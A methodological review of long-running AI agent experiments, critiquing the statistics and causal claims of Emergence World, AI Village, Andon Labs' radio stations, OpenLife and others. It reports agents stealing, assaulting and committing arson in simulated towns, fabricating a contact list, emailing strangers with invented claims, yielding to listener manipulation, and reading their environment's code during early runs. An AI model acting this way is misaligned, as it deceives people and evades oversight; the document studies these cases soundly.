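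Two people should then label the same actions independently, without knowing which world or month each one comes from, since someone who expects drift may find it. For rare behaviour, the percentage on which they agree is a misleading measure. Suppose each of them flags ten actions out of 1,000, and five are the same. They agree on 99% of the actions, but on only five of the 15 that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

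κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.99, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both had flagged ten actions at random, 0.9802. The result is 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Researchers can also get better agreement by asking for less detail. Altmann discusses a method in which observers record only whether a behaviour occurred at least once in an interval. Two observers will agree that a mother glanced at her infant even if one saw a single glance and the other saw three. Altmann found no use for which she would recommend the method. Labelling whole agent-days only by whether they contain deception also hides how often it occurred, because a day with one false claim gets the same label as a day with fifty.

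When two people disagree on a label, a third can decide, but the original labels are worth keeping. Lee and colleagues treat the final human label as the truth when they measure a judge's errors. If agreement between people is only halfway between chance and perfect, the judge's apparent mistakes will include many cases the definition leaves unclear.

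## Experiments that run parallel worlds from the same start

*Emergence World* is the best-known attempt to find what causes the behaviour of groups of agents by comparing worlds that differ in one respect. Akkil and colleagues gave five simulated towns the same rules, starting resources and ten roles, and varied only the language model behind the agents. Two other experiments started agents from a common state and gave them no task.

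### Staying alive in *Emergence World*

Four of the towns ran on one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. In the mixed town, three agents ran on Grok, three on Gemini, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. The towns were planned to run for 15 days.

An agent's energy falls constantly. If it reaches zero, the agent dies and takes no further part in the town. Recharging costs compute credits, and each agent starts with three. Every few days the agents pitch their recent achievements to one another and vote on who should get new credits. An agent that wins nothing can ask its neighbours for credits or steal them.

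The tool for stealing takes everything a nearby agent has, up to ten credits. Two other tools let an agent punch someone or set fire to a building, which closes the building for four hours. Akkil and colleagues count these three acts as crimes, and say they included the tools to create genuine moral dilemmas. The tool descriptions label all three acts illegal or criminal, but other parts of the prompt encourage violence. Agents also have to keep up their "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" role description calls for manufacturing conflict, through physical confrontation if necessary.

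These texts were the same in every town, so they can't explain why the towns turned out differently. They do affect what a crime count means, because a model that plays its part wholeheartedly will commit more crimes. One line of the prompt did differ between towns, because it told each agent which model it ran on. The experiment didn't need this line, and an agent told that it is Grok may behave as it expects Grok to behave.

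Agents make collective decisions at the town hall, where a proposal needs the support of 70% of them to pass. The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a full town a proposal needs six more votes. A successful proposal can change the rules, move credits, or create or delete an agent. In the mixed town, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. According to a blog post about the study by Akkil and colleagues, Mira described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

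### What happened in the five towns

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Violations | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | None | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 5.3% of actions | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok | 0, after about four days | 4.6% of actions | Few, mostly in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 0.4% of actions | None |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, or roughly 1.4% of actions | The most of any town, close to 55% in favour |

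Survival and lawfulness are barely related in this table. The Gemini agents stole, fought and burned buildings to the end, and all ten survived. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but died because they didn't do what was needed to keep their energy up. That is a failure of competence and only weak evidence about safety.

In the Grok town, fighting began within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, which hit back within the same minute. About an hour later, a third agent threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Retaliation like this continued until every agent was dead.

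The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity, and added 32 articles to the town's constitution over the run. Only about seven of their 332 votes opposed a proposal. Some opponents may have arrived too late to vote, because voting closes automatically once a proposal has enough support, but Akkil and colleagues call this level of agreement a rubber stamp. The audit of the deception flags also confirmed more lies in the Claude town than in any other.

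News reports gave different figures. Fortune (2026) reported 183 crimes in the Grok town, and Desmarais, in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, reported 352 for the mixed town and more than 680 for Gemini. These figures match the company's blog post, but the paper gives 237 for the mixed town, and neither document explains the gap. The 237 also need a recount because they include at least one threat, which isn't among the three crimes, and because the paper attributes 28 arsons to an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another.

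Total crimes are also a poor basis for comparison, because the Grok agents had only four days to commit them. The blog post reports nearly four times as many crimes in the Gemini town as in the Grok town (683 against 183), but the daily rates are almost equal, at about 46 each. In the mixed town, crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour was saturated or that the agents had developed some restraint. According to the blog post, seven of the ten agents died at around that time, which would be a simpler explanation. Crimes per living agent per day would show whether the survivors became more peaceful.

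### Do agents pick up bad habits from their neighbours?

The most widely repeated finding is that Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but turned to intimidation and theft when they lived with agents running on other models. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and take it as evidence that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

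The evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. If violations occurred independently, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.6 to 8.8 violations, or a rate between one in 13,000 actions and one in 930.

Kade committed all three violations in the mixed town, where it took 4,122 actions. It committed none in its 1,826 actions in the Claude town. If Kade were equally likely to break a rule with each action in both towns, the chance that all three violations would fall in the mixed town would still be (4,122/5,948)³, or 33%, because it was more active there.

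The nine other agents in the Claude town also committed no violations, which strengthens the case. If those nine were as busy as Kade, the two Claude agents in the mixed town took about 31% of all the Claude actions, and the chance of all three violations happening there by luck falls to 3%. But the violations weren't independent. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and had twice burned the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. If these count as a single episode, the chance rises to 31%.

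It is also doubtful that the episode is drift, if drift means a lasting change. Kade retaliated against one agent on one day and committed no other violations in the run. A Claude agent might do the same on its first day if someone burned its home, which never happened to any agent in the all-Claude town. Researchers could test this by adding a scripted arsonist to new Claude towns, early in some and late in others. If retaliation is equally common in both, the agents didn't need ten days among badly behaved agents to learn it.

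The Grok agents attracted less attention but offer better evidence that an agent's behavior depends on the other agents in its town. Their violation rate was 4.6% in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, where they committed ten violations in 2,277 actions. At the higher rate they would have committed about 105, so the drop is large even allowing for some clustering of violations.

Part of the fall in violations among the Grok agents may come from their roles. In the mixed town, Grok ran the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini ran the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, both of which were in the first fights in the Grok town. Comparing only Grok's three roles across the two towns would remove this problem, and the existing logs should be enough to do it. Akkil and colleagues make such a comparison for only one role, Kade's, which had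 a violation rate of 3.6% on Grok and 0.07% on Claude. They attribute the fall among the Grok agents to the "low-violation majority" around them, but elsewhere they write that the Claude pair lived among a "high-violation majority" in the same town.

Both descriptions are partly right, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three. Flora's rate was 7.8%, thirteen times Anchor's 0.6%, although both ran on the same model in the same town. If Flora had committed violations as rarely as Anchor, Kade might have had nothing to avenge, and the paper would have had no example of normative drift.

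### Is the first week enough?

Akkil and colleagues also observe that the towns visibly diverged within the first week, and suggest that early records could predict how a deployment ends. But they noticed this pattern after the runs ended and didn't test it on new runs.

For two of the five towns there was nothing left to predict, because by the end of the week all their agents were dead. Violations in the first days wouldn't have helped much with the others. These are the running totals of actions that the study's judge model flagged, including false flags:

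| Town | Flags by day 3 | Flags by day 7 | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 244 | 414 (all dead) | No survivors |
| Gemini | 90 | 249 | Ten survivors |
| Mixed | 30 | 127 | Three survivors |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 23 | No survivors |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | Ten survivors |

The towns with the most and the second-fewest flags both died out. The Claude town received its first flag on the tenth date of the record and ended with 29, all for deception, so a one-week study would have missed its main fault.

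With only five outcomes, someone who looks through eleven indicators will easily find one that fits. A proper test requires fixing the rule first, for example "fewer than two grants per agent by day 3 means collapse", and then applying it to new towns. Ten correct predictions out of ten would rule out an accuracy below 74%.

The outcome labels are also loose. They were assigned by hand using a written rubric, under which a town that loses more than half its agents has collapsed. The GPT-5-mini town was nevertheless labelled "dysfunction", a category the rubric reserves for towns whose population is intact.

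### The unpublished repeats, and who benefits

The unpublished runs of each town followed the same broad pattern, which is encouraging, but Akkil and colleagues don't say how many runs there were or how they chose the "representative" one. If the Claude town was run three times and its agents survived every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. A small table with a survival count for every run would add more than any of the eleven indicators.

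The paper acknowledges most of its other limits. All five towns had the same ten roles. The models were mostly cheap variants, chosen to keep down the cost of a long run, so the results may not apply to each company's best model. The study also left temperature and context size at each vendor's default, so it compared models together with their settings. The paper makes no statistical claims about which model is better, and describes its observations as illustrations of what the platform can reveal. It goes further elsewhere, stating in a heading that safety needs to be a property of the whole ecosystem and calling for certifiers to test models in mixed populations. That advice seems sensible, but it doesn't depend on this study's results.

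Their main remedy is to have software check every tool call and block any that breaks a rule, regardless of the agent's goals. The blog post concludes that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of autonomous AI. All six authors work for Emergence AI, which Fortune describes as an enterprise AI startup, so the company may well profit if its customers agree. The experiment didn't test this remedy, since the arson tool worked in all five towns and none was run with stricter checks. Blocking the tool would stop arson, but a study could usefully test whether the agents would then look for other ways to hurt each other.

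### Agents with nothing to do

The towns had no overall goal, but their agents had roles, needs and a prompt that urged them to act. On day 12 an agent named Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions by its fellow agents, with four predictions to be scored later. It also built a brick monument to the dead. The prompt and Lovely's role at least strongly encouraged this work, which Akkil and colleagues present as spontaneous. The prompt describes science as the richest calling in the town, and Lovely's role was to preserve shared history.

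Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed most of that encouragement. He ran six models three times each, with one agent per run, and told the agents they had no task and could do what they wanted. They could read and write notes and message a human operator, but couldn't run programs or affect anything outside. Each run lasted ten cycles. Each cycle ended when the agent finished a response, which became a private note to itself for the next cycle.

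Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent on the model o3 invented a variant of an algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a simulation it had no means of running, and found four bugs by working through the code in text.
- In four, the agent ran experiments on itself. One on Gemini predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong.
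- In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

The agents pursued projects in every GPT-5 and o3 run and philosophy in every Claude Opus run. Szeider calls these models deterministic in this respect. Three out of three runs is weak support for that, since a model that chose projects only 37% of the time would still choose them three times in a row about one time in 20. He also set the models' randomness to zero or close to it, which makes similar runs less surprising. Yet Grok, one of the models with randomness at zero, was the only model to show all three patterns.

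The agents also weren't fully isolated. The Opus agents sent the operator an average of 7.7 messages per run, compared with 0.7 for the o3 agents, and the replies influenced what they did next. When one Opus agent linked its own nature to a theorem in logic, the operator questioned the link, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead. Conversation with the operator may partly explain the agents' philosophical tone. Runs with fixed replies, or none, would separate the operator's influence from the agents' own tendencies.

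No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. If all the runs were comparable, that would rule out a rate of such behaviour above about 15%. But ten cycles is short, and an agent with only a notebook and a message box has few ways to try. Szeider names both the duration and the tools as limits.

### Thirteen copies of one island

The best replicated of these experiments comes from MIT. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed each of thirteen agents alone on an identical simulated island for 30 hours of real time. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and had no internet access. Each island had some high platforms, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring that the agent could carry, stack or throw. Every hour the software restored the island and cleared the agent's working text, leaving only the files the agent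 had written.

The researchers added the hourly reset after finding that agents became less active and often fell into idle loops after a few hours in a single session, even with compaction. The 30 hours are therefore 30 one-hour sessions with notes carried over between them, and the main experiment totals 390 agent-hours.

The isolation was also a response to problems in early runs, any one of which would have spoiled a comparison between islands. Without a sandbox, agents read the program code that defined their world, or came across parallel runs and began to interact with them. Some worked out from the names of surrounding folders that they were subjects of an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing.

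The thirteen histories differed a good deal despite the identical start. Most agents built towers, laid out patterns and climbed. Several made up sports, such as bowling with the rock. Eight of the thirteen reached the island's highest point (the 95% interval for the share of such islands where this would happen is 32% to 86%). Agent 12 never climbed onto any platform and drew a new figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions. If researchers had run only one island, they might have seen only Agent 12's behavior and concluded that Claude likes to draw and can't climb.

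Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has the features of play. That is hard to judge because their prompt describes the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, and whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. They also ran five agents with a shorter prompt that omitted this description, which is the right control, though five runs can reveal only a large difference. Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu, who told MIT Technology Review that the agents might simply be following the prompt or imitating humans. Phillip Isola, one of the paper's authors, likewise attributes the behaviour to human culture and Anthropic's training, but stresses that it affects what the agents can do later.

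That later effect is the strongest part of the study because the researchers tested it with a control group. They gave the thirteen experienced agents and thirteen new ones an hour each on four set tasks. When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the new ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. The experienced agents did no better at building a single tall tower, and two of them did worse than every new agent.

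The model was the same in both groups, so the difference had to come from the files. The researchers tested which notes mattered by erasing one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and comparing five runs of the edited agent with five of the original on each task.

| What they erased | Effect |
|---|---|
| Agent 2's note that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes | Average number of towers fell from six to two |
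| Agent 7's false note that towers need thrown blocks, because placing is unreliable | Its towers became taller |
| Agent 1's note that a throw in mid-jump goes higher | Time to land a block on the high point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes, but it got more objects up there in the separate task |

Agent 7's false note resembles the backup agent's rule. The note stayed in memory and made the agent worse at a task that beginners managed, and deleting it helped. But not every false note lasts. Agent 9 recorded that the rock couldn't be placed, then tried again from a higher spot and succeeded. Cloos and colleagues picked the three agents they edited, so the results show that a single note can carry a skill or a mistake, but not how often this happens.

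The people who built the island didn't know about the mid-jump throw. A coding model had added the physics behind it, unasked, while writing the simulator, and about half of the agents found it. An environment can contain possibilities that its designers don't know about, and these may include ways out.

### How many worlds a causal claim needs

Researchers can draw causal conclusions from a controlled comparison only at the level where they repeat it. The MIT team repeated whole histories 13 times and memory edits five times, so its causal claims are about individual notes. *Emergence World* changed the model used for a whole town, but its published data contain only one town of each kind, so they can't support causal claims about the model's effect.

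Suppose researchers run n worlds under each of two conditions, and a behaviour appears in every world of one condition and in none of the other. No result could be clearer. The probability of a split at least this extreme if the condition made no difference is

p = 2/C(2n, n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n worlds out of 2n. With one world per condition, p is 1, which means that the comparison on its own is no statistical evidence at all. With two it is 0.33, with three 0.10, and with four 0.03. Four worlds per condition is thus the minimum for the usual 5% threshold. A study with five conditions has ten pairs to compare, and needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. Dividing 5% by ten raises the minimum to six worlds per condition, or 30 in all.

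Real differences are rarely this clear. The next table gives the number of worlds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance threshold.

| Share of worlds that show the behaviour | Worlds per condition |
|---|---|
| 80% against 20% | 13 |
| 90% against 50% | 25 |
| 30% against 10% | 72 |

An experiment needs fewer worlds if earlier runs have shown that towns with the same model hardly differ from one another. The repeats that Akkil and colleagues didn't publish are important because they could show how much such towns differ.

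To test influence between agents, researchers would keep two Claude agents in fixed roles and run the other eight on Claude in half the towns and on Gemini in the other half. If one of the two commits some violation in 10% of the all-Claude towns and 50% of the mixed towns, the test would need 25 towns of each kind. Running 50 towns of ten agents for 15 days would take 7,500 agent-days, slightly more than the whole example study. If a staged arson on day 1 provokes the same retaliation, towns could stop after two days, which would reduce the total to 1,000 agent-days.

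Cloos and colleagues put the model fees for all the MIT experiments in their paper at about $8,000. Those experiments add up to roughly 1,300 agent-hours, so the fees were about $6 per agent-hour. As a rough estimate, the 50 full-length towns would cost about $1.1 million at that rate and the two-day version about $144,000, though agents that act less often would be cheaper.

Even a well-replicated comparison between models would show only that the model matters, not which part of its training does, and it would have to be repeated for the next version. The example study could show even less, because if its four worlds were divided between two conditions, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.33. It makes more sense to run all four under the same conditions and test causes on copies restored from saved states. Researchers can then change one note or remove one event, and repeat the test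 as often as the budget allows.

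## Field observation of agents left running for months

The AI agents observed for the longest periods are also among the least isolated. AI Digest has run the AI Village since April 2025, giving its agents real email accounts and open internet access. Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses and reports on what goes wrong, has had four agents running radio stations since December 2025. OpenLife, a research project in Japan, started its first agent in March 2026 and gave it a budget to survive on. In all three projects, strangers could reach the agents, and the operators kept changing the set-up during the run. The records are good evidence of what agents do over months of contact with the real world, but it is much harder to learn from them why the agents did it.

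### The AI Village since April 2025

Each agent in the Village has a Linux computer, full internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a group chat with the other agents. Every one to four weeks, AI Digest sets a new goal, such as raising money for charity or finding subscribers for a newsletter, and the public can watch. Tekofsky counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December 2025.

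| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Could people write in the chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Yes, until partway through the last goal |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | No |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | No |
| February 2026 | 11 | 4 | No |

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents still ran for four hours every weekday in May 2026. The AI Village blog was still publishing new episodes on 8 July, which makes a run of at least 15 months. If the agents worked every weekday in 2025, they built up roughly 5,000 agent-hours that year, which the forty agents of the example study would reach in about five days. But some of the Village's agents have notes that go back months, and they have dealt with real donors, customers and spam filters.

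### Three episodes from 2025

In the Village's first three months, the agents organised a public event. OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. Every other agent came to believe the list was real, and each lost more than eight hours to it, about four days' work at two hours a day. Tekofsky blames the agents' readiness to agree with one another. Any of them could have asked to see the list. The event still took place, with 23 people in a park in San Francisco. The deceived agents are not independent cases, because they all got the belief from o3 or from each other.

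When the agents competed to sell merchandise online, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded the failures in its memory as software faults, which led it to expect more faults when it misclicked again. Eventually it concluded that it was trapped and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". AI Digest's staff had to step in. The agents ran for two or three hours each weekday, so the two weeks amounted to only 20 to 30 hours of work.

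This resembles the backup agent's bad rule, because the note produced the evidence that seemed to support it. Gemini's complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers, even though those computers worked.

The third episode involved the roughly 300 emails that Claude agents tried to send to strangers in the autumn. The agents were promoting a tool that helps people find benefits they can claim, and later an online game. Most of the emails contained invented claims about partnerships or users. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had also made up the addresses for the rest, which limited the damage. If an agent reused a draft, the agents may have decided to make something up far fewer than 300 times.

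AI Digest afterwards told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. That was right for the people receiving them, but it ended the observation. If the agents now send no false claims to charities, they may be obeying the new instruction.

Agents sometimes benefited from copying each other. In a contest to win as many video games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have on their own. When AI Digest repeated the contest without the shared chat, the agents stuck with whatever game they had found first. This is one of the few direct comparisons in the Village's history, and it is much stronger evidence of the chat's effect than any single episode could be.

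### One instance of each model

Gemini 2.5 Pro's despair could come from the way Google trained it, or from two bad weeks that it recorded in its memory and kept rereading. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh instance would develop the same pattern. Observers can't tell from the Village, because each model there has a single instance with a single memory.

A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Let m be what the model contributes to some behaviour, say the number of complaints per week, and let h be what this instance's history contributes. The record contains only the sum, m + h. A second instance of the same model, with its own history, would give m + h′. The difference between the two is h − h′, which is a first indication of how much history matters. With several instances, the researchers could average the histories out and estimate m. (In reality the two parts probably interact, since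 a model that worries easily will write more worrying notes.)

A later case from the Village shows how memory can distort an agent's beliefs. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 kept a long list of discussion threads that it believed it had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". AI Digest's staff looked up earlier versions of its memory and found that the agent had noticed other agents repeating themselves in some social media threads, and had sensibly marked those threads as not worth answering. When it later condensed its notes, it described the threads as a threat to its sanity. Anyone who saw only the later list would probably have blamed the model rather than its memory.

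The same difficulty affects the Village's most encouraging result, that agents from late 2025 did much better than those from the spring. Unlike o3, GPT-5.2 has not abandoned its goals for spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro gets past setbacks without signs of distress. Some of that improvement is surely real, since in the same chess tournament Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed eight.

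But the newest models had been in the Village for only weeks or a few months when Tekofsky made the comparison, so they had less time to pick up a bad note. AI Digest also retires agents that can't use the tools or that derail the others, which raises the average even if no model gets better. It dropped Grok 4 because the model couldn't work out how to call the tools, and o3 after months of spreading invented information.

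### The fundraiser that AI Digest ran twice

The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025. In 2026, AI Digest set a charity goal again, with newer models and a similar number of hours, and the agents raised $510. The total fell by about three-quarters, but nobody who watched the agents believes they became that much worse.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About $2,000 | $510 |
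| People in the chat | Yes | No |
| Followers on Twitter | Hundreds, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Barely ten, for GPT-5.4 |
| What the agents did just before | Nothing, as this was the first goal | Spent a week talking to outside agents |
| Novelty | Probably the first AI-run fundraiser | A repeat |

Tekofsky thinks the main reason is that people were less excited. Viewers had been the main donors in 2025, when they could also chat with the agents and help them. By 2026 many people used agents at work, and a fundraiser run by agents was no longer very novel. This is plausible, and AI Digest could test part of it by checking how many 2025 donors had been in the chat.

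The totals from the two fundraisers are not directly comparable as measures of the agents, because the amount raised depends as much on the donors as on the agents, and the donors had changed, partly because of the first fundraiser. A proper comparison for the new agents would have required AI Digest to restore the 2025 agents with their old memories and run them again in 2026. Those agents would probably have raised less than $2,000 as well.

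The previous goal also influenced the agents' behavior. The 2026 agents had just spent a week on social networks for AI agents, and they then addressed most of their appeals to other AIs, which have no money. The total might have been higher if AI Digest had set the goals in a different order.

Counting the agents' output would be no better. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments, or 99.9%. A more useful measure would depend on the agents and little else, such as the share of their appeals that reached a real person and contained no false claims.

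### Andon Labs' four radio stations

Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) describes a simpler experiment, in which four agents each run an internet radio station day and night. Each agent buys songs, plans the schedule, writes and speaks the commentary, searches the web, answers posts on X and keeps the accounts. Each started with $20 and the same prompt to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. The prompt included the line "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever."

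The post, dated 13 May 2026, says that the agents had been running for half a year. The Decoder repeats the figure in its headline, *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. But Gemini's station began on 10 December, 154 days, or about five months, before the post.

Andon published dates for Gemini's station, so changes on air can be set against changes of model.

| Date | On air | Model |
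|---|---|---|
| 10 December | Warm, natural links between songs | Gemini 3 Pro |
| About 14 December | Mass disasters paired with ironic songs | Gemini 3 Pro |
| From 17 December | Corporate jargon creeps in | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 6 January | First "Stay in the manifest" | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 10 January | The phrase occurs 80 times a day | Gemini 3 Flash |
| 14 January | 229 times a day | Gemini 3 Flash |
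| By February | About 99% of commentary follows one template | Gemini 3 Flash |
| From 30 April | | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The jargon is poor evidence of drift because it appeared after Andon replaced the model, and a new model may talk differently. The disasters are better evidence, since the same model had been presenting for only four days when it followed an account of a cyclone that killed an estimated 500,000 people with the song "Timber". Its reasoning shows that it chose the song deliberately, for the line about something going down.

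The catchphrase is the clearest example of drift in the record. It first appeared 20 days after the change of model and eight days later reached 229 uses a day, or about one every six minutes. The new model may have been more prone to such habits, but a swap in December can't by itself explain why the phrase was absent on 5 January and constant by 14 January. A likely explanation is that the agent could see its own recent scripts and imitated them, so each use made the next more likely. Andon could test this by restoring the station to its state on 9 January, deleting the phrase from everything the agent reads, and checking whether it returns.

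The daily count should also be divided by the number of pieces of commentary the agent produced that day. Once the phrase is in every piece, its daily total can rise only if the agent talks more often, so a levelling off after 14 January would not mean that the habit had weakened.

The template lasted 84 days. If it began in early February, it ended at the end of April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro took over from Gemini 3 Flash. In that case, 84 days is a minimum, because Gemini 3 Flash might have continued using the template if it had not been replaced.

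The agent running Claude's station turned to activism after a single news story, while it was on Claude Haiku 4.5. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with help from ChatGPT, adds that it became preoccupied with ethical and political questions and at one point tried to stop broadcasting. Because a news story isn't an instruction, a lasting change like this counts as drift, even though the trigger came from outside. One station and one story aren't enough to tell whether any upsetting story would have had the same effect, or whether the agent would have become political without one. Andon had moved the station to Claude Opus 4.7 by May, so a calmer tone since then could be due to the new model.

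### What the public launch changed

The stations had almost no listeners for months. Andon launched them publicly in mid-May, and thousands of people tuned in. Shimabukuro gives figures from the company's 7 July follow-up.

| Station | Listening hours since launch | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 |

The stations took in about $5,700 in under eight weeks, whereas the most notable deal before the launch had been Gemini's $45 for a month of advertising. The increase does not show that the agents had learned to do business, because the launch was itself a large intervention. In the Hacker News thread *We let AIs run radio stations*, a cofounder posting as lukaspetersson called the revenue "so far terrible" and invited readers to try to strike a sponsor deal. According to Shimabukuro, the agents mostly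 spent the money on more songs and did little to find listeners.

Some of the new listeners tried to manipulate the agents. Somebody paid Grok one dollar, and Grok treated the payer as a major sponsor and mentioned it 131 times. Others got Gemini to change languages and, once, to play a Nazi marching song, for which it apologised. This weakness may have been there since December, but an agent with no listeners could not have shown it.

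Shimabukuro calls the four stations a rare like-for-like comparison. They had the same prompt and tools, but each model ran only one station, and a popular station becomes more popular as people recommend it to their friends. Andon also paused Grok's station after it had deteriorated badly, which reduced Grok's total if the pause came after the launch. The table is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves, though it is a fair account of the four stations.

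### OpenLife and the agents that grew apart

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks to see whether the agents could keep themselves going without an assigned task. They analysed the record up to 11 June 2026. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4, a smaller model run on the researchers' own hardware. The scaffold was a modified version of OpenClaw, the software used in *Agents of Chaos*.

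Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget of $600 would count as dead. No agent earned enough to avoid this. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day, which kept the agents going but removed the pressure that the experiment was designed to study. In mid-June the first agent, sami, sold one copy of a book of its own essays to a stranger, earning $5.

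The main evidence that the agents grew apart comes from a measure called the silhouette score. It uses the same kind of number lists as clustering, in which texts with similar content lie close together. For each text, let a be the average distance to the same agent's other texts, and b the average distance to the texts of the nearest other agent. The score is

s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

If a text's average distance is 0.4 from its own agent's other texts and 0.5 from the nearest other agent's texts, its score is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. A score near zero means nobody could tell from the content which agent wrote the text.

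The average for texts that agents wrote unprompted was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then settled well above its starting level. The average for their Discord chats stayed near zero throughout. A researcher who sampled only the chats would have concluded that the six agents were interchangeable.

Differences between models can't explain the rise in the score, because the agents ran on four models from the start. But much else changed while the score was rising. More agents joined, the researchers rewrote the system prompt in late April, and the basic income began in May. Masumori and colleagues point out that the score also reflects subject matter. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music and another made animations from text characters, so their writing would be easy to tell apart even if they had the same temperament.

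The existing data allow a better test, which is to compare the two Claude agents with each other and the two Gemini agents with each other. If the agents in each pair also grew apart, the model can't be the reason. The weeks before the new prompt are also worth analyzing separately, because the new prompt was the largest intervention. For a cleaner result, the researchers would need several agents on one model that all start on the same day, which is how the MIT team set up its thirteen islands.

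### Drift or intervention?

Masumori and colleagues removed a prompt that told the agents they had no goals of their own and should not pursue self-preservation. The new prompt described them as "artificial life, living in the real world". The researchers also relabelled the speakers in the transcripts from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Afterwards the agents posted far more on their own initiative. The researchers say the new prompt plausibly caused much of this increase, though they can't cleanly separate its effect from other causes. To the extent that the prompt caused the increase, the agents were following an instruction to behave like living things.

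Another problem is that the paper's measure of initiative depends on how busy the chat is. It counts a message as spontaneous if nobody else had posted in the previous 15 minutes. Suppose an agent posts at times unrelated to the chat. If others post 12 messages an hour at random times, the chance that the previous 15 minutes were silent is e^(−3), or 5%. At two messages an hour, it is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so the agent would seem twelve times as spontaneous even though its behavior hadn't changed. This effect may partly explain why the spontaneous share stayed high after 9 May, when the number of messages fell. The steep rise in late April is harder to explain this way, because the agents were posting more then.

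Operators also tend to intervene when something is going badly. Masumori and colleagues rewrote the prompt because the agents showed so little initiative. In the summer of 2025, AI Digest's staff set goals for the agents but otherwise stepped in only when agents seemed to give up or had technical problems they couldn't solve. If an agent's performance varies by chance from week to week and staff help only after bad weeks, the next week will on average be better whatever they do. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes useless interventions look effective.

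Researchers can learn more from a change by staggering it, which takes little extra effort. Masumori and colleagues could have given three agents the new prompt in April and the other three the same prompt two weeks later. If all three agents in the first group had become more active at once and none in the second had, chance would produce such a clear split only 10% of the time. That would be much better evidence than comparing activity before and after the change. Staggering works only if the agents don't talk to each other in the meantime, since those with the old prompt could copy the others.

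Where the record is already complete, researchers can look for periods when nothing changed. AI Digest's dated list of changes makes this possible for the Village. It would be difficult for OpenLife, because its researchers added processes, sensors and tools throughout, often at the agents' request. They defend this as part of their method, since they wanted to see what an agent needs to survive and then build it. That is a reasonable way to develop a system, but it means that an agent's setup differed between March and June even where its model was the same.

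### Which patterns recur

| | AI Village | Radio stations | OpenLife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | At least 15 months, 2–5 hours each weekday | About 7 months to July 2026, day and night | About 12 weeks, waking on a schedule |
| Isolation | Almost none, but no people in the chat since mid-2025 | Almost none, but few listeners before May 2026 | Almost none |
| Replication | One group, one instance per model | One station per model | One group, with two agents each on two of its four models |
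| Main interventions | New goals, models, hours and rules | New models, public launch, a paused station | New prompt, basic income, new software |

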